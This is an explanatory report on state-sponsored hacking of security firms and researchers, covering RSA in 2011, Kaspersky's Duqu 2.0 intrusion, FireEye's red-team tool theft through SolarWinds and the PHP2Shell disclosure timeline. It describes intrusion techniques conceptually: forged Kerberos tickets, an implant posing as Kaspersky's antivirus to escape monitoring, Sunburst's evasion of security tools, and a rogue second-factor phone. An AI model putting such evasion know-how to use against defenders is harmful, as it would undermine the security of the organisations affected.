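# State-sponsored campaigns against security researchers and security firms

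## What security researchers and firms hold that states want

Governments, and groups working for them, use intrusion, theft and deception against people who find software flaws and companies that defend computer networks. These targets are harder to fool than most people and more likely to notice an attack, which makes them seem an odd choice. States have pursued them since at least 2011, when intruders broke into RSA, an American maker of login tokens. They also targeted the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky in 2014 and the American firm FireEye in 2020. In January 2021 Google exposed a North Korean group that had posed as fellow researchers. *State-Sponsored Threat Actors Target Security Researchers* (Condon and Rudis, 2021) called that campaign the latest in a chain that also included SonicWall, Mimecast, Malwarebytes and CrowdStrike.

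States target security researchers and firms for what they know and keep, including vulnerabilities and exploits. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. An exploit is code that uses the flaw to break in. Many flaws never get a working exploit, and writing one can take longer than finding the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw, or an exploit for it, that the vendor does not know of or has not yet patched, so a victim who has installed every available update can still be compromised.

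Google uses a narrower definition, counting only flaws that attackers exploited before a public patch existed. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 such zero-days in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. That is a small number for all the world's software, even allowing for undetected ones, and it helps explain why governments pay so much for exploits.

Attackers often need an exploit chain, a sequence of exploits that each get past one layer of protection, because phones and browsers put several layers between an incoming message or web page and the rest of the device. If the chain needs no action by the victim, the attack is called zero-click. A patch for any one link can break the whole chain, so attackers continually need spare exploits. A successful attack usually leaves behind an implant, which is spying software that stays on the device. The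 implant receives commands from a command-and-control server, which the attacker controls, and sends stolen data back to it.

### One flaw from discovery to patch

PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the web, had a severe flaw in 2026, and the people who fixed it have given dates for nearly every step. The first signs date to 2024, when the security firm Quarkslab audited the language. While fixing a problem Quarkslab had reported, a PHP developer noticed another. If a request ran out of its allotted memory at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-built data behind and later treat it as valid. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the developers suspected that an attack was possible but found no concrete way to carry one out. They then spent months stopping and restarting work on competing fixes,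 each of which risked breaking something else.

On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to run code on a PHP server without logging in. Calif had been auditing PHP for less than two weeks under an OpenAI programme. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause on the same day. The security firm Wiz reported another line of attack on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more in September.

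Everyone involved then followed coordinated disclosure, the custom of telling the vendor about a flaw first and publishing details after a fix or a deadline. Until then, the flaws were unreleased findings, known to the finders and the vendor but not to the public. Daubois, a member of the PHP security team, writes in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (2026) that the team opened a formal advisory on 27 August and a draft fix on 25 September. The finished fix, dated 18 October, changed 390 files. Release was due on Thursday 22 October. On the Tuesday before, an anonymous post about the flaws appeared on the forum Hacker News, screenshots of it spread, and the security firm watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP released the fix a day early.

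A spy with access to the right mailboxes could have stolen something different at each stage. In 2024 the spy would have found only a suspicion, but a state with good engineers might have worked out the rest and then had close to two years to use it. From 11 August until the leak ten weeks later, the spy could have stolen a zero-day that worked against default settings on a common type of web server. Calif, OpenAI, Wiz and PHP all had information about it. From 25 September the spy could also have stolen a draft fix, which would have shown exactly which code was wrong.

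More people tend to learn about an undisclosed vulnerability as the fix's release approaches, because companies that package the software for others want the fix ready in advance. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, faults one such company, Chainguard, for shipping fixes before the embargo ended.

InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt on 17 October, three days before the leak and four days before the patch. If the attempt was genuine, someone outside the circle knew of the flaw while it was still officially secret, but they need not have stolen that knowledge. Two teams reported this flaw on the same day, so a third could have found it without telling anyone. There is also some doubt about the early sightings in general, as Barnes argues that the exploit reports Chainguard's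 chief executive cited in the company's defence do not hold up. The evidence from after the leak is clearer. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), a record from decoy servers that begins on 20 October, lists its first exploit-like request at 21:57 UTC that evening, about seven hours after the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating. The decoys could not be broken into, so the record shows only attempts.

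The patch gap is the time between the writing or publication of a fix and its installation on users' machines. Once the fix is public, attackers no longer need to steal anything, because they can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. InfoQ reports that on release day operators were still working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the package and how to tell that it had arrived. Greig reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026) that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass exploitation activity began shortly after the release and that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. The official patches covered only versions 8.2 to 8.5, so some of those servers may never be patched.

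### Five things worth stealing

An attacker has at least five reasons to break into a security researcher's or firm's systems, the most obvious being to steal information about unfixed flaws.

1. Unreleased findings and exploits. The American cybersecurity agency's notice on the North Korean campaign, CISA's *Threat Actors Targeting Cybersecurity Researchers*, lists exploits and zero-days among the things the attackers were after.
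2. Attack tools. Security firms write red-team tools, attack software that they use to test their clients' defences, and it works just as well against anybody else. FireEye lost its collection in 2020.
3. Knowledge of what defenders have detected. A spy who can read an investigator's notes learns which implants to abandon and which are still safe to use. Coviello (2011), in *Written Testimony*, told Congress as RSA's chairman that state intruders watch the incident responders who are hunting them and change their behaviour to suit.
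4. Source code and product access that lead to customers. Security products sit at the points where other organisations decide whom to let in, and RSA's customers found out what that means.
5. Information about clients. A security firm may know how a client's network is laid out and where it is weak. FireEye said that its intruder mainly sought information about certain government customers.

Some of those who hold unreleased findings can now also use AI models that are withheld from the public by their makers because of their hacking ability. Earlier in 2026, the PHP Foundation had PHP scanned with one such model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

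### RSA, 2011: through the locksmith

RSA sold SecurID, a small token that displays a new number about every minute. A user logs in by typing the number along with a password. The server holds the same secret value as the token and uses it to calculate the same number. Someone who steals a password therefore also needs either the token or its secret value, which would let them calculate the numbers themselves.

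In August 2011, Mikko, of the Finnish firm F-Secure, described the then-current theory of the RSA attack in *How We Found the File That Was Used to Hack RSA*. According to this theory, a state wanted military secrets from the contractors Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman but could not get past their SecurID tokens, so it attacked RSA, which made the tokens.

The attackers got into RSA by email. RSA's own account, quoted in Breaking Defense (2012), describes two messages sent over two days to two small groups of employees, none of them an obvious target. The subject was a recruitment plan for 2011. One employee retrieved the message from the junk folder and opened the attached spreadsheet. The spreadsheet contained an object for Flash, Adobe's animation and video software, which exploited a flaw that Adobe had not yet patched. The exploit installed an implant called Poison Ivy and closed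 the spreadsheet. Poison Ivy then connected to its command-and-control server, which gave the attacker full access to the machine and to every network drive its user could open. The intruders went on to collect login details and use them to reach more valuable targets, according to Wanner's summary of RSA's account in *RSA/EMC* (2011). F-Secure thought the email and the implant were unremarkable but the exploit was advanced. It also called the attack as a whole advanced, because the intruders had hacked a security vendor just to get at its customers.

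RSA detected the attack while it was in progress, but not in time to prevent the theft of data, and disclosed it on 17 March. Its open letter said that the intruders had taken information related to SecurID. RSA was "confident" that this did not allow a successful direct attack on any customer, though it might weaken the tokens' protection "as part of a broader attack". Such an attack came in May, when intruders broke into Lockheed Martin's network. The Register's *Stolen RSA data used to hack defense contractor* (2011) reported that Lockheed called the theft "a direct contributing factor". RSA confirmed the connection in June and offered customers replacement tokens. ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* quotes the head of a testing company who also faulted Lockheed, pointing out that it had had more than two months' warning and arguing that it had done very little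 with it.

Accounts differ on how much harm followed. Coviello told Congress in October 2011 that RSA knew of only one attack in which the stolen information had played a part, and that the victim had reported it as unsuccessful. Five months later, the head of US Cyber Command described more serious consequences. Alexander (2012), in *Statement of General Keith B. Alexander*, told senators that intruders had breached the systems of some users outside the Defense Department soon after the theft, and that at least one defence contractor had fallen victim to counterfeit credentials. Coviello had a product to defend, while Alexander was describing how well his own command had protected the Pentagon, which replaced all its RSA tokens. Neither gave enough detail to resolve the disagreement, but both accounts link the theft from RSA to an attack on another organisation.

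### Deciding who did it

At the same hearing, a senator asked Alexander for unclassified examples of Chinese attacks, and he named RSA. Breaking Defense's account of the exchange includes no evidence for the accusation. The passages on RSA in his written statement do not name a country.

That is a fairly typical attribution, a judgement about who carried out an attack, made with a stated or implied level of confidence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, US government investigators start with the attacker's tradecraft (methods and habits), the malware, and what the attack did. They then examine the infrastructure, such as the command-and-control servers, and combine all this with what government and industry know about the attacker's likely intent.

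In the RSA case, the implant reported to an internet domain long used in similar espionage attacks, which is real evidence of a link between them. The use of Poison Ivy is very weak evidence, because anyone could get it. Reuse of private code is much stronger evidence. If two implants share an unusual routine that nobody else has, they probably share an author or a supplier, although an attacker may have planted the resemblance. Trend Micro's *Threat Attribution Framework* tells analysts to expect false flags, shared servers and imitation of other groups, and to rely on patterns that recur over many campaigns.

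This kind of evidence can more easily show that the same people carried out two attacks than reveal who they are. To name a government, investigators usually need a mistake that exposes a person or a place, or a source that only intelligence agencies have, such as intercepted messages. Private firms sometimes manage to name one. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) tied years of espionage to a numbered unit of the Chinese army and included a section on the identities behind the operation. More often, firms cannot establish who was responsible. According to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*, Google could directly attribute the exploitation of only 42 of the 90 zero-days it tracked that year, and it tied 18 of those 42, definitely or probably, to companies that sell surveillance software.

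Government statements can draw on secret sources, which makes them more informative than a company's report but much harder to check. A study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung found that states only occasionally mentioned technical evidence in their official public attributions, and gave a level of confidence or likelihood in only a few.

When American intelligence agencies attach a confidence level to a judgement, the words have a set meaning. "High confidence" means that the judgement rests on high-quality information from multiple sources, though the agencies' own definition allows that it may still be wrong. "Moderate confidence" means that the information is credible and plausible but not good enough, or not well enough corroborated, for high confidence. "Low confidence" means that the information is scant or questionable. All three describe the evidence rather than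 the probability of the conclusion, so an agency can say with low confidence that a country was very likely responsible. Security firms use the same phrases without a common scale, and a company's "high confidence" can rest on anything from a decade of tracking one group to a few matching servers.

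## The Duqu 2.0 intrusion into Kaspersky, 2014–2015

On 10 June 2015 Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus firm known for exposing governments' hacking operations, announced that spies had been inside its own network for months. It called the intruders' software Duqu 2.0 because much of the code matched Duqu, a spying tool that researchers had found in 2011. It also published a long technical paper on how the intrusion worked. Kaspersky blamed a state but did not say which one.

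### From one employee to the whole network

Kaspersky's *The Duqu 2.0 Technical Details* (2015) traces the intrusion to an employee in one of the company's smaller Asia-Pacific offices. How the intruders got onto the employee's computer is still unknown. Kaspersky suspects a targeted email, mainly because someone had erased the mailbox and browsing history. Virus Bulletin (2015), a trade publication, reports that the intruders erased them once Kaspersky began disconnecting critical systems and they realised they had been discovered.

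The Kaspersky employee's computer had every available update, so Kaspersky thinks the intruders used a zero-day. One candidate is a flaw in how Windows handled fonts. In 2011 the Duqu group had hidden an exploit for an earlier font flaw in Word documents, which ran the attackers' code in the kernel, the core of the operating system, when opened. In June 2014 an attack on an international organisation used a similar exploit for a new font flaw and shared some features with Duqu. Nobody recovered an exploit from the employee's computer, so this first step is an educated guess.

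The intruders then needed more than one employee's access. Companies usually group their Windows computers into a domain, run by central servers called domain controllers. Kerberos, the Windows login system, gives each user a signed electronic ticket listing the user's groups. Domain controllers did not check the signature properly and accepted altered tickets, so anyone with an ordinary domain account could pose as a domain administrator. Microsoft fixed this flaw in November 2014 in bulletin MS14-068. Kaspersky has no copy of the exploit for this flaw either, but its logs matched the signs that Microsoft had told customers to look for. The intruders also logged in with password hashes, the scrambled forms of passwords that Windows keeps, which can be used without knowing the passwords.

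A domain administrator can install software on any computer in the domain, so the intruders could now spread without further exploits. They used Windows Installer packages, the format IT departments use to distribute ordinary programs. They encrypted the contents and supplied the key only when they launched the package, so a package found on its own was unreadable. They also changed the encryption, compression and file names for each victim, so that an antivirus firm that found one infection would struggle to find the others.

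Most machines received a small implant of about 500 kilobytes that waited for commands and could load more code. Domain controllers and computers of particular interest got an 18-megabyte version with plugins for stealing passwords, taking screenshots, mapping the network and extracting text from documents. Kaspersky found more than 100 variants of these plugins, compared with six known in the 2011 Duqu.

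### How the implant used Kaspersky's antivirus for cover

The implant had to run in the kernel to hide from security software. 64-bit Windows normally loads a driver (a program that runs in the kernel) only if it has a valid digital signature, which identifies the company that made it. The intruders bypassed this check with a zero-day in Windows that let a program with no special rights run code in the kernel. The exploit then loaded the attackers' driver directly into memory. In Kaspersky's tests, the exploit worked on every version of Windows from XP to 8.1.

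Kaspersky's antivirus has a main program, avp.exe, which runs like any other application, and a driver, klif.sys, which monitors files and processes from inside the kernel. The main program can request that the driver treat a process as trusted and not interfere with it. To make that request itself, the implant loaded a copy of avp.exe into its own memory, changed a few bytes near the start of the copy and began running from there, so that its requests appeared to come from the antivirus.

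That would not have been enough, because since 2010 Kaspersky's driver, klif.sys, had also checked for the company's digital signature before accepting commands. To get past this check, the attackers' driver altered the functions that klif.sys used to identify the calling process, so that they returned the genuine avp.exe. The antivirus then stopped scanning and monitoring the implant. Its self-defence feature, which normally protects the antivirus from being shut down by malware, also prevented administrators from shutting down the implant.

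Kaspersky's driver probably could not have prevented this on its own, because both drivers ran in the kernel with the same powers and either could falsify what the other checked. The attackers had built the implant for use beyond Kaspersky's offices. It recognised more than 20 Kaspersky products and could disguise itself as software from eleven other security firms by starting the genuine program and replacing its code.

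### Surviving a reboot

The implant ran almost entirely in memory, so restarting a computer removed it. The intruders accepted this because it made them much harder to find. Security tools are good at spotting odd files and drivers on a disk, and investigators can copy a disk to study later, but investigating Duqu 2.0 required capturing a computer's memory while it was still running. The intruders kept the implant on servers that rarely restarted and used those servers to reinfect computers that had restarted.

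A power cut could still have wiped out the whole operation, so the intruders installed drivers on a few gateway machines that connected the company's network to the internet. *The Duqu 2.0 persistence module*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, explains that each driver waited for a message containing a secret keyword and recorded the address it came from. The driver then passed traffic from that address to the file-sharing or remote-desktop service of an internal server. From outside, this looked like ordinary encrypted web browsing. The intruders could log back in with passwords they had already stolen and reinstall their malware.

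Unlike the rest of Duqu 2.0, these drivers were stored on disk as normal files, and on 64-bit Windows they needed a valid digital signature. The attackers signed one on 19 February 2015 with a certificate belonging to Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones. Foxconn had used the same certificate for Dell laptop drivers two years earlier. Kaspersky found no other malware signed with it, which suggests that the group stole it directly rather than getting it from a leak, but nobody has confirmed a break-in at Foxconn.

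The certificate may have exposed the attackers. Engadget (2015), citing WIRED, says it was so rare that its presence on Kaspersky's network raised suspicion. Kaspersky's press statement, *Duqu is back* (2015), says more broadly that in early spring a prototype of a new product for detecting advanced attacks showed signs of an intrusion during a test on the company's own network. The two accounts are compatible. An attacker can buy the antivirus products on the market and adjust an implant until none of them detects it, but cannot easily test it against a prototype that only its developers have.

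### What the intruders were after

The intruders had come partly to study the prototype. According to the press statement, they wanted details of Kaspersky's products for detecting advanced attacks, its secure operating system, its fraud-prevention product and Kaspersky Security Network, the cloud service that gathers reports from customers' machines. They were also very interested in the company's current investigations. They ignored sales, marketing, communications and legal staff. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the compromised systems belonged to virus researchers and product developers. *Kaspersky Finds New Nation-State Attack* (Zetter, 2015) adds that the intruders wanted to learn how Kaspersky's detection worked so they could evade it.

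An October 2017 New York Times story, also published by the Anchorage Daily News as *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets* (2017), gave more detail on the investigations. The intruders seemed most interested in Kaspersky's work on the Equation Group, its name for hackers at the US National Security Agency (NSA), and on Regin, a campaign the story ties to Britain's GCHQ. Those files would have shown which American and British operations Kaspersky had noticed and what it knew about the intruders' own operations.

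Kaspersky admitted the theft of intellectual property but said that it had found no interference with its systems, and that its products, customers and partners were safe. It described the stolen information as "in no way critical to the operation of the company's products". This is only partly reassuring, because the attackers may have learned how to evade the products even if the products kept working. Kaspersky also made these statements before its audit had finished, about an implant designed to leave no traces, and it had a commercial interest in reassuring customers. In November 2017 Kaspersky (2017) said that it had still found no intrusion in its networks other than Duqu 2.0. The next known campaign against it, Operation Triangulation, began in 2019.

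### What the operation cost

Kaspersky counted "up to three" zero-days. It recovered the kernel exploit, saw signs of the Kerberos exploit in its logs and only suspected the font exploit. Microsoft had patched the font and Kerberos flaws in the autumn of 2014, months before Kaspersky noticed the intrusion. Only the kernel flaw was still secret, and Microsoft patched it on 9 June 2015 after Kaspersky reported it. Several copies of the kernel exploit carry dates from July and August 2014, which Kaspersky thinks are genuine, so the attackers had probably had it for more than six months when Kaspersky found it.

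The operators lost more when Kaspersky published its analysis of the whole platform, because every security firm could now look for Duqu 2.0. IBTimes UK's *Duqu 2 malware uncovered* judged that they had probably wiped it from other victims' networks as soon as they knew they had been found. The same article quotes Kaspersky's estimate that the platform had cost around $50 million to develop and maintain. That figure is a guess, and Kaspersky, as a victim, had good reason to make its attacker look formidable, but a platform with this many components was certainly expensive.

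Kaspersky's researchers thought that the attackers had made "a huge bet" that they would stay hidden, and had lost. eWeek's *Kaspersky Lab's Own Network Hit by Cyber-Attack* quotes the company's founder, Eugene Kaspersky, as saying "It's stupid to attack a cyber-security company," because sooner or later the company will find out. But the attackers had months of access before they were found. A state that knows what a major antivirus firm can detect, and what it will soon be able to detect, can protect its operations wherever that firm has customers. If the reports of 2017 are right, the access also produced intelligence that changed American policy, which would make the attack more worthwhile than it seemed in 2015.

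### The case for Israel

Strong technical evidence links Duqu 2.0 to the 2011 Duqu. Both programs log their activity as numbers, and they use the same unusual numbers for the same events. Their core modules share much of their structure, and both hide stolen data behind small image files in nearly the same layout. Because nobody had published Duqu's source code, Kaspersky concluded that the same people wrote both programs or that the two sets of developers worked together.

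The older Duqu is in turn linked to Stuxnet, the program that destroyed about a fifth of Iran's uranium centrifuges and that the New York Times describes as a joint American and Israeli operation. Duqu and Stuxnet shared much of their code, though Duqu was for spying rather than sabotage. Securelist (2011) attributed both to "the same gang". The link also rested on weaker evidence, such as a Duqu driver labelled as coming from JMicron, a hardware maker whose stolen certificate had been used to sign part of Stuxnet. Sophos cautioned that a shared certificate proves little, since attackers can get stolen certificates from several sources.

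The choice of victims suggests a state preoccupied with Iran. Kaspersky found infections at venues for the talks between Iran and six world powers over Iran's nuclear programme. The venues included three luxury hotels in Europe, according to DW's *Cyberattack targeted Iran talks?* (2015). The group had also launched a similar attack around the event marking the 70th anniversary of the liberation of Auschwitz, which many foreign dignitaries attended.

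Most clues about the operators' working habits come from 2011. Server logs from that year suggested that they worked less on Fridays, took Saturdays off and started their week on Sunday, in a time zone two or three hours ahead of Greenwich, which fits Israel well. By 2014 the group had learned to fake most of the dates in its files and had begun planting false leads. One gateway driver used the keyword "ugly.gorilla", the nickname of a hacker whom the FBI wanted over Chinese army espionage. Another used "romanian.antihacker". Kaspersky thought this was either a false trail to Romania or an imitation of a phrase common in server logs. Virus Bulletin's *Duqu 2.0 found to target security company* (2015) reports a suggestion that it was a dig at Costin Raiu, who led Kaspersky's research team.

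It is unclear whether Israel acted alone or with the United States. Kaspersky found one victim that both the Equation Group and the Duqu group had infected, and took this as a sign of two separate, competing organisations. Several Duqu 2.0 targets were in the United States, which the New York Times also took as a sign that Israel acted alone. Neither argument is conclusive, since allies sometimes spy on the same target without telling each other.

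None of this evidence is enough by itself to identify the government responsible. The attribution to Israel relies on current and former officials who anonymously told American newspapers in 2017 that Israeli intelligence had broken into Kaspersky in 2014. Israel's deputy foreign minister had denied the hotel spying in 2015, according to CBN's *Israel Denies Using Virus to Spy on Iran Nuke Talks*. Kaspersky's statements have been inconsistent. In July 2017 its founder told the Israeli newspaper Calcalist that the hackers had "offices North of Tel-Aviv", according to Kahan (2017) in *Israel Exposed Russian Hack into U.S. Intelligence, the New York Times Reports*. Three months later a company spokeswoman said that it had no knowledge of an Israeli hack. Israeli responsibility is still by far the most likely explanation, because the officials' account agrees with technical evidence that Kaspersky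 had published two years earlier.

### What the intruders reportedly saw

The same officials said that the Israelis had discovered another espionage operation by chance. According to the New York Times, the Israelis watched in real time as Russian government hackers used Kaspersky's software to search computers around the world for the code names of American intelligence programmes, and gave the NSA screenshots and other documents as proof. In the Washington Post's narrower account, which appeared as Los Angeles Times' *Israel tipped off the NSA* (2017), the Israelis saw NSA hacking tools on Kaspersky's network in 2015 and warned the agency, whose own investigation then found that the Russian government had the tools. Both newspapers traced the leak to an NSA employee who had taken secret material home and put it on a computer running Kaspersky's antivirus.

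Such a search is technically possible because antivirus software has to read every file on a computer. It compares the files with signatures, which are patterns that identify known malware, and can send suspicious files to the company for study. Vendors commonly test new detections with silent signatures, which report a match without alerting the user. Someone able to write signatures could create one that matched a secret project's name. At the time, about 400 million people used Kaspersky's products, including officials at some two dozen US government agencies.

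Kaspersky agreed that it had received NSA material but gave a different account of how. Securelist's *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident* says that the company was hunting Equation Group malware when its software found some on a computer in the Baltimore area in September 2014. The software sent back a compressed archive, as it would with any infected file. An analyst found malware, source code and four Word documents with classification markings in the archive and told Eugene Kaspersky, who ordered the archive deleted. The company says it kept only the malware.

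Kaspersky also suggested how the tools might have reached Russia without its help. The user had apparently switched off the antivirus to install a pirated copy of Microsoft Office, which contained an implant that gave outsiders access to the computer. Over two months, Kaspersky's software raised 121 alerts about other malware on the machine.

This reply answers the Washington Post's version quite well. Any antivirus firm investigating the Equation Group would have had its tools on the network, and an intruder could have seen them there in 2015 even though the archive was gone. The Russians could also have obtained the rest through the infected copy of Office. The reply does not account for the live searches in the New York Times story. To explain those, Kaspersky suggested that spies watching an analyst's screen had misunderstood what they saw. In 2015 one of its analysts had written a signature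 containing the word "secret" to catch malware that searched for files with such names, and a screenshot of that could look damning. But the New York Times described searches for the code names of American programmes and results that went back to Russian intelligence, which is a much more specific claim than a suspicious word on a screen. The screenshots that might settle the matter have not been published.

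Even if the searches happened, Kaspersky may not have known. The New York Times noted that Russian intelligence could have exploited the software from outside or planted people in the company. Russian intelligence could also have intercepted customers' data, which passed through Russian internet providers subject to state surveillance. Kaspersky said it encrypted this data and did not decrypt it for the government. Andrei Soldatov, an expert on Russian surveillance, was "very, very skeptical" that this kept the authorities out, because the firm needed a licence from the FSB, Russia's security service, to handle encrypted information.

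On 13 September 2017, before the newspaper stories appeared, the Department of Homeland Security gave civilian agencies 90 days to remove Kaspersky products. It reasoned that Russia could exploit the software "whether acting on its own or in collaboration with Kaspersky". The New York Times reported that the order was based largely on intelligence from the Israeli intrusion. Later that month, a classified American report concluded that the FSB had "probable access" to Kaspersky's customer databases and source code.

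In 2024, the Commerce Department imposed a much wider ban, barring Kaspersky from providing antivirus software or security services in the United States or to Americans elsewhere (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers*, 2024). Sales had to stop on 20 July and updates for existing customers on 29 September (SiliconANGLE, *US bans Russian antivirus software maker Kaspersky over national security concerns*, 2024). The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) notes that the government also restricted dealings with some of Kaspersky's senior leaders and exports to some of its companies.

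## The theft of FireEye's red-team tools, 2020

On 8 December 2020 FireEye announced that a state had broken into its network and stolen red-team tools. The company investigated break-ins at other organisations and had handled more than 1,000 that year. Five days later it announced that the intruders had got in through a routine software update that thousands of other organisations had also installed, including several American government departments.

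FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, testified to both houses of Congress in February 2021. He had founded Mandiant, which FireEye bought after Mandiant published a 2013 report on Chinese army hackers.

### From SolarWinds to FireEye

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that IT departments use to monitor their networks and that therefore has broad access to them. Attackers had breached SolarWinds by October 2019. When its chief executive testified in February 2021, the company still had three theories about how they got in.

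A software company's build system turns source code into the files that customers install. The attackers tampered with SolarWinds' build system and left its source code alone, so the programmers would have found nothing wrong by rereading their code. According to Mandia's testimony in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2022), the attackers first did a dry run with harmless code. They then sent out the implant, which FireEye named Sunburst, in Orion updates between March and June 2020. SolarWinds signed these updates as usual, so they looked genuine to customers.

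FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) describes how Sunburst behaved on a customer's server. It did nothing for up to two weeks, which made it hard to connect odd behaviour with the update. It then checked for security software, disabling some products and staying inactive while others were running. Next it looked up a domain name containing an encoded version of the customer's network name. The attackers could tell from this lookup who had installed the update, and their reply either shut the implant down or sent it to a command-and-control server. From then on its traffic imitated Orion's.

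Mandia said this gave the attackers "a menu" of about 17,000 organisations. They went further into only a few of them, including FireEye. Microsoft knew of about 60 such victims, and the White House counted roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

The implant on FireEye's Orion server could evidently contact the attackers over the internet, but Orion does not need an internet connection to work. Senator Ron Wyden told the hearing that the Internal Revenue Service had put Orion on a server without one, so the implant there could not contact the attackers.

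### The second phone

Once inside a chosen network, the intruders first stole passwords and other login credentials so that they could return posing as employees. FireEye also required employees to enter a code from their phones when logging in, so the intruders registered a phone of their own to an employee's account.

Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told the House that this produced an alert in late November 2020. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, so this one would have been easy to dismiss, but FireEye's staff followed up and found that the employee had not registered a new phone. Sebenius (2020), in *Cybersecurity firm FireEye discloses that it was hacked, sending its shares spiraling*, reported that FireEye had found a suspicious login that passed its two-factor check. That fits Mandia's account, since a registered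 phone would have let the intruders pass the check.

The intruders left little else to notice. They connected from about two dozen American internet addresses that nobody had linked to an attack before. In this campaign they generally removed their implants once they had working passwords, and used different passwords to enter a network and to move around inside it. Mandia told the senators that the intruders had been in FireEye's network for several months but were active only occasionally, perhaps for three hours one day and then not again for a week.

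FireEye put about 100 people on the investigation. After following every other lead, they turned to Orion because the earliest trace of the intruders was on the server that ran it. The Orion update contained 18,000 files, 3,500 of them executable, and the investigators had to work through more than a million lines of low-level code to find the implant, Sunburst. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day, along with ways to detect Sunburst. It then worked with Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy to trigger the implant's shutdown mechanism. This did not remove intruders who already had other ways into a network.

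Several senators wondered whether the campaign would still have been running if FireEye had not discovered it. Mandia thought somebody would have found it eventually. He said the officials he briefed were not surprised, because people had noticed strange behaviour on certain networks but could not explain it. But the implant had been in circulation since March, and neither the government nor any other victim had found it. By targeting a security firm, the attackers probably lost access to many other victims, much as Eugene Kaspersky had warned after Duqu 2.0.

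### What the tools could do

FireEye (2020) said that the tools ranged from simple scripts for scouting a network to frameworks similar to Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, two well-known attack kits. Some were public tools that FireEye had altered to get past basic detection, and its own staff had written others. FireEye had already released many of the tools in a free software package. Picus Security's *Tactics, Techniques and Procedures (TTPs) Utilized by FireEye’s Red Team Tools* identifies another group of tools that worked through programs built into Windows, which attackers like because their presence on a computer is not suspicious.

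None of the tools contained a zero-day. They mostly imitated attacks that the security industry already knew about, which is what a client needs from a test of its defences. FireEye listed 16 flaws that people should fix to make the tools less effective, according to Palo Alto Networks, another security firm. Radware's examples from the list include a Windows flaw catalogued in 2014 and a 2020 flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email server.

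Exploits for known flaws still work on unpatched systems. Paturi (2021), in *Unpacking the CVEs in the FireEye Breach*, reports that the security firm Qualys found 7.5 million instances of vulnerability to the tools among its 15,700 customers. Five flaws accounted for more than 99% of them, one of which let an attacker take over a Windows domain controller. Qualys sells software that finds unpatched flaws, so it had a reason to publicise a large number, and a single computer can account for several instances. But its customers paid to have such flaws found, so other organisations had probably patched less.

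FireEye did not think the theft would greatly improve the attacker's abilities. A state that could do what these intruders did at SolarWinds did not need someone else's exploit for a 2016 Windows flaw. The New York Times reported that a state might still want the tools for risky operations, to avoid exposing its own best ones. Less capable attackers would have gained more if the thief had published the collection.

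### Publishing the countermeasures

FireEye did not know whether the thief meant to use the tools or publish them, so it prepared for both. It released more than 300 countermeasures with its announcement on 8 December, about two weeks after the alert, and had more than 500 by the time Mandia testified. They included detection rules in formats that other companies' products could read, such as Yara rules, which describe text or code in a file, and Snort rules, which describe patterns in network traffic. FireEye put the rules online for anyone to use, together with the list of flaws.

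A stolen attack tool is most useful while defenders cannot recognise it. Once they have installed a detection rule for it, anyone who uses the tool unchanged risks raising an alarm and exposing the rest of the operation. The thief can rewrite the tool, but that takes time and testing, and a group with the skill to do it well could probably have written its own. The list of flaws is harder to get round, because rewriting an exploit does not help against a company that has patched the flaw it targets.

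Picus Security found that the Yara rules for certain tools checked only for a project identifier, a number that programming software writes into the finished file. A thief with the source code should have been able to change that number in minutes. These rules would still have caught careless users, and they revealed almost nothing about how the tools worked.

After publication, FireEye's testers could no longer count on those tools going unnoticed at clients that had installed the rules. The company's shares fell by as much as 9.8% on the news. Its lawyers said it had no legal duty to disclose the theft when it did. RSA had been much vaguer in 2011 about what its intruders took. Palo Alto Networks wrote that FireEye had done more than was required and more than companies had done in the past.

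FireEye could do this because it knew what the intruders had taken and because patches for the flaws existed. Publishing the details of a stolen flaw that is still unpatched would help other attackers before customers could protect themselves.

Nobody appears to have confirmed a case of an attacker using the stolen tools. CISA's *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020) said that the agency had received no reports of malicious use, and Mandia said on 26 February 2021 that FireEye had received none either. This is good evidence that the thief did not publish the collection or share it widely, but weaker evidence that the thief never used any of it. Many of the tools were close to free software that plenty of other attackers use, and a rewritten version might have evaded the detection rules.

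### The Shadow Brokers' release of NSA exploits

The obvious comparison in December 2020 was with the Shadow Brokers, a group nobody has publicly identified. In August 2016 it offered to sell hacking tools that had apparently come from the NSA. CRN's *FireEye Hacked By Nation-State Group Seeking Government Info* says the files the group released included exploits for routers and firewalls from many vendors. Cisco confirmed that one exploit used a flaw in its firewalls that it had not yet patched.

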